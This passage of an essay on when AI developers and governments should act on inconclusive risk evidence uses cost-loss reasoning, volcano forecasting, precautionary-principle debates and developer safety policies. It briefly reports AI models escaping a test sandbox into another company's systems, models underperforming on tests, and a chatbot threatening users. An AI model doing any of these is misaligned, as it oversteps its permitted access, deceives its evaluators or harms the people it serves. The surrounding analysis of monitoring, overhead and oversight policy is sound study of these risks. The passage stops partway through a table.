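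Each tree was trained on about 1 in 307 of the quiet windows, which makes the odds of an eruption look about 307 times higher than they are. A score of 0.89 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1. Dividing by 307 as a rough correction gives odds of about 1 to 38, or a probability of 2.6 percent. That is close to the 2.5 percent cost-loss ratio, but the match may be partly luck, because the correction assumes that the votes would be accurate probabilities if quiet windows really were that scarce. Dempsey and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated the votes.

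A forecast is calibrated if events given a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. The 2020 model's alerts show how far its scores are from that. With a threshold of 0.8, it would have issued 58 alerts in nine years, and five of them, or 8.6 percent, would have contained an eruption. Raising the threshold to 0.93 would have cut the number of alerts to 26, of which 15 percent contained one. (These percentages are higher than the corrected 2.6 percent partly because an alert lasts at least two days and so covers many windows.)

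The 2026 study contains further evidence that the best threshold depends on how a model scales its output. The best threshold was 0.89 for a model trained only on Whakaari's eruptions and 0.62 for one trained on other volcanoes, although the costs of closures and eruptions were the same for both models. If both models' outputs were calibrated probabilities, the costs alone would determine the threshold and the two figures would agree.

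AI developers also have to translate test scores into probabilities. A model that answers 89 percent of the questions on a biology test does not necessarily have an 89 percent chance of being dangerous, and a developer that sets its threshold at 50 percent is not necessarily accepting a 50 percent risk. Volcanologists can calibrate a score by counting how often eruptions followed it, or they can skip the probabilities and find the alert threshold that would have led to the smallest losses in the past. Both methods need a record that includes some disasters. For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers have to rely on models of how it might occur, and two developers using the same test may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same score.

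### What a false alarm costs in AI

The most visible harm from a false alarm is delay. After one of its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI raised its security standards for research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that meeting those standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Counting every day of delay as lost would overstate the loss if staff and computers have other useful work. When Anthropic postponed a large training run in November 2026, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them. If so, Anthropic lost much less than six weeks of work.

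Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces, then sends anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though it says the figure varies widely between tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of work would be a sixth of the total.

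Most of this overhead comes from testing, and OpenAI would incur it even if no alarm sounded. Part of it has been a response to an alarm since August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If Astra turns out to lack those abilities, the overhead from the extra monitoring will have been due to a false alarm.

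Such estimates go out of date quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens conversations for misuse in two stages. A classifier that uses little computing power checks every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only those the first flags. This reduced the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 while providing similar protection. A developer that calculated its threshold with the older figure would have overestimated the overhead of screening more than fivefold.

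The same design also blocks fewer legitimate requests. If a filter wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, it blocks a million out of every billion. In the two-stage system, a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a closer look, so the developer can make that stage more sensitive without refusing many more people. The harm from wrongful refusals is hard to estimate from their number, because a chemistry student may find the answer in a textbook within minutes, while a vaccine researcher may lose weeks.

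The developer may be harmed most by losing ground to rivals. StanislavKrym quotes the passage announcing Anthropic's delay, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead. A proposal for a collective pause, described on a Fudan University website, is based partly on the argument that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

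When one company overtakes another, any harm to the public depends on how careful the new leader is. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60 percent if a competitor does. Under those assumptions, the chance of disaster would double from 20 to 40 percent if Anthropic alone stopped. The numbers are illustrative and apply to a company that leaves the race for good. A short delay would increase the risk much less, because the company would probably still be among the leaders afterwards.

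Finally, a false alarm delays the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a future cure would save 1,000 lives a day, each day of delay means 1,000 more deaths. It is hard to estimate how many days a given false alarm would add. A late product launch at one company delays medicine very little if researchers can use a rival's model instead.

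### What a six-week delay prevents

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining shows that the benefit of a response can be as hard to estimate as its cost. The company postponed this long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a start towards the industry-wide rules he wants.

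Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly 6 percent of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

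The group expects a much larger effect from a response that sounds shorter. Anthropic has also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make further models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These medians come from wide distributions, and the longer delays assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The comparison between the two responses is still informative, because a wait for each new model slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development, whereas postponing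 a single training run leaves most of that process unaffected.

An estimate of the postponement covers only part of what Anthropic hoped to gain. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a dangerous model, that work could be very valuable even if the next model arrived on schedule. It might also be worth little if the remaining problems need years of research. Lifland takes roughly that view of alignment. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead over China is too short for it to manage that alone. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little in his essay about needing other countries to agree.

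Their disagreement affects the threshold because it concerns e, the share of the loss that the response prevents. The 2 percent threshold in the earlier example was based on a response that prevents half of the loss. If the response prevents only a twentieth, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Someone could therefore be more worried than Amodei about misaligned AI but less willing to accept this particular delay.

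If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably also postpones the benefits that need the same capabilities by only a few days. A critic who weighs six weeks of lost medical progress against two days of added safety is using two different assumptions about what rivals and other researchers do during the delay.

### Recoverable and irreversible misses

The break-in that led OpenAI to tighten its security was a missed warning, but the damage was recoverable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills when the models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI stopped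 the riskiest research runs and restored them one at a time under stricter controls.

A developer can estimate the cost of a recoverable miss by adding up the damage to victims, the repairs and the lost working time, and may then subtract something for what it learned. For example, OpenAI now monitors far more of its research, so the same failure is less likely to recur, and the next estimate of L can be based on an actual case.

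That process no longer works when a miss is irreversible. The theft of model weights is an intermediate case. It may do no immediate harm, but nobody can recover the copies, and every later safeguard has to allow for them. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI are the extreme cases. A volcano agency can accept a bad year because its savings accumulate over decades. After extinction, there would be no later years in which an otherwise good policy could make up for the loss, and nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

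Losses that people call catastrophic vary enormously in size. The volcano study uses an American value of a life of $12.5 million. At that value, Karnofsky's tripwire figure of $100 billion in damage equals 8,000 deaths. The deaths of all 8 billion people alive would be a loss a million times as large, even without counting anyone who might have lived later. Economists derive such values from small changes in individual risk, so multiplying them by the world's population gives at best a very rough lower bound. Still, the gap shows why a serious cyberattack and a loss of control need different values of L and separate triggers.

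Estimates of the probability differ widely as well. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at 15 to 25 percent. Another guesses that he would put it below 1 percent if Anthropic were the first to build superintelligence. With a threshold of 2 percent, these figures would lead to opposite decisions, but they aren't directly comparable, since the higher one covers every developer and the lower one assumes that Anthropic succeeds first. In his own essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and societies do.

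Setting a trigger requires an estimate of the probability that one particular model is dangerous if no one responds, which is narrower than either of these numbers. Suppose the total risk is 20 percent, spread evenly over 20 future models. Each model then carries a risk of about 1.1 percent, which is below the 2 percent threshold even though the total is ten times that threshold. An even spread is unlikely, since later models will be more capable and all the models may share the same training flaw. But anyone who puts an overall estimate of doom into the formula is assuming that all of the risk comes from the model being tested.

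### Who pays for each error

At Whakaari, closures cost tour operators and visitors money. A missed eruption kills visitors, guides and other workers, and public agencies have to handle the rescue and the legal consequences. Ardid and colleagues warn that tour operators may lobby against closures. An operator that considered only its own costs and losses could, in good faith, choose a higher closure threshold than a public agency using the same forecasts.

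The split is sharper in AI, partly because much of what a delayed developer loses goes to its rivals. The table below divides the costs from the earlier example (C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.5) among the parties, using invented shares that add up to the same totals.

| | Cost of responding | Loss from a miss | Probability that justifies responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 10 | 40% |
| Rivals | −1.5 (a gain) | 10 | Any |
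| Users and the wider public | 0.5 | 80 | 1.25% |
| Everyone together | 1 | 100 | 2% |

The developer's threshold is 20 times the one that is best for society as a whole. Responding to an alarm costs the developer twice the net cost to society, because customers who move to a rival are a loss to the developer but not to society. The developer also bears only a tenth of the loss from a miss, since a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. Rivals would want the alarm to go off even with no evidence. But if they are less careful than the developer, the customers and influence they gain create additional risk, which raises the public's cost of responding.

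Governments may count a different set of harms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* distinguishes commercial, national and human perspectives on AI development, and notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A government that fears losing its lead to China would count that risk among the harms of a delay. Lifland would count part of the same delay as a benefit, because a pause could show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown.

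These differences matter because the developer usually both supplies the estimates and makes the decision. Even a careful and honest calculation will give the wrong threshold for the public if C and L count only the company's own costs and losses. A rule that bound all developers equally would bring the thresholds closer together. If the rule kept competitors from taking a delayed developer's customers, the developer's cost of responding in the table would fall from 2 to 0.5 and its threshold from 40 to 10 percent. That is still well above the public's threshold, because the developer would bear only a small part of the loss from a miss.

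## Choosing a default for inconclusive evidence

Tests often neither confirm a danger nor rule it out, but the developer must still decide what to do with the model. A default settles this in advance. A precautionary default requires the developer to treat the model as dangerous and respond accordingly until evidence rules the danger out. A permissive default lets the developer continue as planned until evidence shows the danger is real.

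Each default sets a threshold on the probability of danger. Suppose danger counts as "ruled out" when its probability is below 2 percent and "shown" when it is above 50 percent. In the worked example, where the prior probability of a hard world was 10 percent, a developer with the precautionary default responds to any score above −0.38, while a developer with the permissive default responds only to scores above 2.21. Switching to the permissive default reduces false alarms from 65 percent of easy worlds to about 1 percent, but raises misses from 3 percent of hard worlds to 76 percent. About 64 percent of all scores fall between the two thresholds, so in most cases the default determines what the developer does.

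The precautionary default has the lower expected cost in this example (5.8 against 8.8) because the response costs only 1. If the response cost 25, the expected cost would be about 22 for the precautionary default and less than 10 for the permissive one. Defaults matter when people lack or dispute figures for the costs and the probability. A developer with trusted figures would not need a default, since the cost-loss rule would give it a single threshold.

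*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which asks how to treat AI systems that might be able to suffer, points out that a precautionary rule with a probability threshold also has this problem, because nobody can confidently apply the rule if they can't confidently place a system above or below the threshold. One way around this is to decide in advance what happens while the question stays open, as lawyers have long done.

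### Who has to produce the evidence

In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses when a fact remains unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that some legal systems divide it into a burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if that evidence does not convince. A precautionary default puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, while a permissive default puts it on whoever wants the developer to respond.

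Scientists usually assume that two things are unconnected until they have strong evidence otherwise, even if this means overlooking a real connection for years. A developer that reports "no significant evidence of danger" may have adopted the same permissive default without meaning to. Toxicologists who set safe doses do the opposite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that they usually divide a level of exposure that animals tolerate by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. They act on this factor until someone has better data, without believing that people are 100 times more sensitive. This answers the objection that precaution distorts scientific belief.

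At the Wingspread conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists issued a well-known statement that reversed the burden of proof, saying that the proponent of an activity should bear it instead of the public. The proponent has to meet only a set standard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says critics sometimes misread this as a demand to prove safety with certainty. The Carnegie Endowment primer expresses doubt that anyone can ever fully rule out a tripwire capability, so an AI developer that had to do so would have to respond for ever. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) proposes that those who want to build artificial general intelligence show that its risks are "manageable". It presents this as a way of allocating the burden, not a ban, but the requirement could work as either until someone defines "manageable".

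The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for faults. In the worked example, a developer that ran no tests could carry on under the permissive default but would have to respond under the precautionary one.

One practical reason to make AI developers produce the evidence, whichever default applies, is that they often know things about their models that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a developer that must clear its own model has a reason to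 choose easy tests, and the report adds that there is no established way to check, before a release, whether a developer is right that a risk is acceptable.

The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity would provide some evidence that it may cause serious or irreversible harm. Those who want to pursue it would then have to supply information about the activity to get approval. This would spare developers from answering every imaginable fear, without requiring critics to provide proof that only developers could obtain.

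### Deciding by the worst case

Some philosophers base precaution on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule can be applied without probabilities. In the worked example, the worst outcome without the response is a loss of 100. With the response, it is a loss of 51, made up of 1 for the response itself and 50 for the half of the disaster it does not prevent, so responding is the maximin choice.

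Maximin would still favour responding if the response cost 49 and the chance of a hard world were one in a million. In this example, it leads to the same choice as the cost-loss rule would if a hard world were certain. Minimax regret, a rival rule, is less extreme. Regret is the difference between the result a decision-maker got and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the response cost 40, responding could bring a regret of 40 (in an easy world), while holding off could bring a regret of only 10 (in a hard one, where the loss would be 100 instead of 90). Minimax regret therefore favours holding off, while maximin still favours responding. With only two possible worlds, minimax regret leads to the same choice as the cost-loss rule does at even odds, so people who follow either maximin or minimax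 regret act as if they had assigned a probability, even though neither rule requires one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin, though a poor general rule, makes sense under four conditions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, the likelihoods must be unknown or extremely insecure, the decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes must be realistic. Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. Philosophers increasingly defend principles of this kind for possible catastrophes, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) note in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, though many deny that a single precautionary principle covers everything.

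A decision to halt AI training over an ambiguous test fits some of these conditions better than others. The likelihoods are certainly insecure, and almost everyone would find a permanent loss of control over AI unacceptable. But anyone who hopes, like Amodei, that AI will cure most major diseases cares a great deal about the gains that a long halt would postpone. One reply is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Even then, the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, which it is not if the response prevents only half of a catastrophe, so Gardiner's argument supports maximin only when the response is strong.

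Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and critic of the precautionary principle, defends a narrower version that does not need maximin. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. That is a reason to do the cost-loss calculation properly rather than abandoning it. Sunstein also appeals to the difference between risks with known probabilities and uncertainty without them, and argues that officials may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and the benefits lie far in the future.

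The philosopher Daniel Steel offers historical evidence for the last of these claims. Regulators have repeatedly delayed action on emerging threats, sometimes with severe results, as with asbestos. Steel also reviewed cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that these had often led to no regulation, or only to a mild and easily reversed measure, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that delay has been the more common mistake in environmental and health policy. It may understate the harm done by precaution, because people can count the victims of asbestos but not the benefits of a product that nobody developed.

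### When waiting has value

Irreversible harm gives a further reason for caution that does not depend on fear of the worst case. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone unsure of a forest's value can preserve it today and still clear it next year, but cannot restore it once it is cleared. If they might learn more in the meantime, preserving the forest has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value and the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

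Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody could recall afterwards. The model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A harmless model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of the next two years, and a dangerous one would bring only a single loss of 100. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average. If the developer waits a year and learns nothing, publishing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it should not publish, and waiting is worth 0. The developer should therefore publish now.

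If a perfect test will be ready within the year, waiting becomes the better choice. A developer that waits will publish only if the model is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Waiting gives up an average benefit of 9 from the first year but avoids an average loss of 10.

| What the developer expects | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| It will learn nothing | 8 | 0 |
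| A perfect test | 8 | 9 |
| A test that is wrong 10 percent of the time in each world | 8 | 7.1 |
| The same imperfect test, but a loss of 200 | −2 | 6.1 |
| A perfect test, and a model it can withdraw after losing only 20 | 16 | 9 |

The case for waiting depends on how much the developer will learn. An imperfect test is worth the delay when the loss is 200 but not when it is 100. The last row could describe a model that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer can withdraw such a model, so releasing it and watching what happens is better than holding it back. Developers may learn almost nothing about alignment from a year of repeating tests that models can recognise. A delay has quasi-option value only if researchers are likely to use it to develop better tests or otherwise learn more about the danger.

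The same argument can count against precaution when the precaution itself is irreversible. Anthony Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) compares the 1974 argument with later work on investment. A firm may also do better to wait until it knows more before sinking money into a project it cannot undo. Suppose that permanently closing a research programme gives up 4 units of value but prevents a loss of 50 if the danger is real, which again has a probability of 10 percent. Closing it now gains 0.1 × 50 − 4 = 1 on average. If the developer will know the truth in a year and can close the programme then, waiting gains 0.1 × (50 − 4) = 4.6 on average. Waiting remains better unless a real danger has more than about a 78 percent chance of causing the disaster within that year.

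Irreversibility favours whichever course keeps more options open. Publishing weights is harder to undo than withholding them, so in that case it supports precaution. But a halt can also cause irreversible losses, such as scattering a research team or permanently giving up a lead, and these count against halting.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle, made in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that the principle "leads in no direction at all". It requires regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation might cause harm too, and so might doing nothing, so the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. The same problem arises with AI, since a halt meant to prevent a loss of control might leave a more careless rival in the lead.

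Defenders reply that few people hold the principle in that form. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein partly agrees in *Paralyzing Principle*, where he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster and compares the precautionary principle to insurance. The rest of the objection is that decisions should count the risks of the precaution as well as those of the activity, which the cost-loss rule already does.

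Tiny probabilities cause a related problem. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a version of the precautionary principle that rules out any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Every option has some such chance, so this version would rule out all of them. The usual remedy is to consider only realistic threats, and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster says this is the one point on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree. To judge whether a threat is realistic, the philosopher David Resnik looks for scientific grounds, such as precedent, analogy or a coherent explanation of how the harm could happen.

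Experiments in which models underperform on tests are grounds for taking hidden capabilities seriously, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the path to a catastrophe. Requiring a threat to be realistic also does not determine how much to spend on it. Two realistic threats with probabilities of 1 in 5 and 1 in 500,000 would both meet the requirement, but they could hardly justify the same response.

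Steel answers both problems by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To apply both requirements, a decision-maker picks a safety target and then the weakest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

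Suppose the rule is to prevent any realistic possibility of losing control over AI, and the proposed response is for one developer to halt alone. If a rival could realistically take over development and lose control, the rule also counts against the halt, which therefore fails the consistency test. The developer could demand stronger evidence before halting, or choose a response that doesn't help the rival, such as better protection of the model's weights. If closer monitoring and a halt would both meet the target consistently, efficiency is a reason to choose whichever costs less.

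This makes the principle usable, though people can still disagree about what is realistic. A developer that wants to continue will readily believe in the careless rival, while its critics may find the rival far-fetched. Consistency at least requires both to apply the same standard of evidence to the danger and to the side effects of the response.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice between defaults when they write rules for AI. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report aims to inform this choice but makes no policy recommendations. The UN Secretary-General took a side in July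 2026, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

People who want more evidence before acting are mostly worried about drastic measures. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. That year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. He and several members of Congress from the state objected that the bill addressed future risks that nobody had observed. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. They argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate, and that policymakers should therefore avoid committing themselves. Gardiner starts from the same lack of probabilities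 and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, so that lack alone cannot settle the dispute. The two sides differ mainly over what counts as a realistic threat and how much society would give up by guarding against it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they ask for. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it threatened some of its users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than hard-to-measure ones. And the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that an unprecedented one won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

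Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and they compare those companies' statements with recent ones about AI, which sound much the same. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. These are good reasons to examine who is asking for evidence and why, but they do not show that the request is wrong. Researchers could count the deaths of smokers, whereas nobody has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

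In the more useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on an ingredient in the food industry. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

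Casper and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must register any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computing power. The rule will catch some harmless models, but each of these false alarms leads only to some paperwork. They call that burden practically negligible, and for registration they are probably right. An independent assessment that delayed a release by two months would be much more burdensome, so not every process rule should have the same low threshold.

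Despite their slogans, both camps would have governments gather evidence now. In 2025 Bommasani and the same co-authors, joined by three others, made more specific proposals: governments should encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. They also acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to prevent action. The camps still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes costly measures.

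### How the cost of the response changes the answer

Most of the case for a precautionary default still holds when a response is inexpensive and reversible. Suppose a developer can keep detailed logs of a model's actions at a cost of 0.01, and this would prevent 5 percent of a loss of 100. The cost-loss threshold is then a 0.2 percent probability of the loss, and few inconclusive tests could show that the probability is lower than that. Gardiner's condition about forgone gains is easy to meet because keeping logs gives up so little, and Sunstein's objection is much weaker because keeping logs rarely creates a grave danger of its own. If the logs also help to show whether the model is dangerous, that justifies an even lower threshold. The economist Alan Randall includes this idea in a precautionary principle that requires less evidence to begin a remedy when the remedy is more likely to produce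 new evidence.

The problem of tiny probabilities remains even for low-cost precautions, because small costs add up. A hundred precautions at 0.01 each would cost as much as the full response in the worked example. Each precaution therefore still needs to address a realistic threat and have a set date for reviewing whether it is worth keeping.

The case for responding to inconclusive evidence is much weaker when the response is both expensive and hard to undo, such as permanently abandoning a line of research. Maximin is then hard to justify, because the forgone gains are large and the response may carry its own catastrophic risk. Arrow and Fisher's argument may favour waiting, and a unilateral measure may fail Steel's consistency test. A developer or government should not respond this way merely because nobody has ruled the danger out.

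Inconclusive evidence is not by itself a reason to wait for proof. Under the cost-loss rule, even a response that costs 25 can be worthwhile at a probability of 0.5 percent if it prevents a loss of 5,000, so someone still has to defend a rough probability. The past delays that Steel documents are a reason to distrust an estimate that favors waiting, especially when it comes from the party that would pay for the response.

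Many responses to AI risk fall between these extremes. A developer can resume training after a six-week pause, but it may not regain the lead it lost. It can use different defaults for different responses, so that it logs, monitors and secures a model as soon as a test is inconclusive but requires positive evidence of danger before a long halt. In either case the developer should have to produce the evidence, because it has access to the model.

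## What happened when AI tests were inconclusive

AI developers and the United States government have already faced this choice. In 2025, two companies strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse even though they could not tell whether their models had reached the thresholds in their own rules.

### Precautions against biological misuse

In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which its policy required for models above certain capability levels. Anthropic recalls that its models had clearly come close to those levels, and that it activated the safeguards despite "substantial uncertainty" about whether the models had passed them.

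To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, mainly to keep people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The standard also requires protection against the theft of model weights, and Anthropic narrowed that requirement in the same month. On May 14, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to guard against. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been, but a company that writes its own rule can make an alarm less burdensome by weakening the required response as well as by raising the threshold.

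Anthropic did all this alone and "at reasonable costs", though it gives no figure. This is close to the best case for a precautionary default, because the response was affordable and easy to reverse and the possible harm was catastrophic. It is still unknown whether the models of May 2025 could have helped anyone make a weapon.

OpenAI reached a similar point that summer. In June, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described the safeguards, testing and outside advice it was preparing. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, in July and rated it High. The rating was a precaution and did not mean OpenAI had found that the assistant could give a novice real help. OpenAI presumably avoided some delay because it had started early on the safeguards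 that a High rating requires.

OpenAI then took the same approach to hacking. In December 2025, it warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. One reason was that models were improving quickly. GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August, and a later model scored 76 percent in November. A developer that started building safeguards only after a model had passed such a test could easily be a model generation late. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

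### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of how its thresholds had worked. The company had planned to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, then use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to do the same. It did add safeguards, and other companies adopted similar policies, but the thresholds created little of the agreement about risk that Anthropic had hoped for.

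Biology is Anthropic's main example. The company's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. A test that both harmless and dangerous models pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so another pass hardly changes the estimated risk.

Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials, to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A late result can still be useful if it is alarming, because a newer model can probably do whatever an older one could. A reassuring result is much less useful because it applies only to a model the company has already replaced.

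Uncertainty led Anthropic to take precautions, but the company says the same uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. The worked example shows how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. In that example, a response was justified if the chance of a hard world was above 2 percent, and an alarm raised a developer's estimate from 10 to 14 percent. A government with the same costs that began at 1 percent would move only to about 1.5 percent after the same alarm, so it would be right to do nothing. The developer's decision to respond would give the government no further reason to worry, because the developer would have responded without the test.

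Some of the ambiguity came from the tests themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also found that it had not designed the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold safety buffer in its policy, and that it had no method for predicting such a buffer with confidence. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal because capabilities were still improving smoothly.

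The same difficulty later arose with AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised with the previous model. Anthropic therefore adopted something close to the required response without declaring the threshold crossed, whereas in biology doubt had led it to apply the whole required response.

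### What version 3.0 of the policy changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. It had originally aimed to make important safeguards a requirement for launching, and even training, new models. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group.

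Anthropic gives three reasons: the evidence was too ambiguous to convince others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

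Version 3.0 replaced some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. It also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months. These describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place, and they must address any gap between Anthropic's protections and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

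Anthropic made three further revisions by the end of May 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
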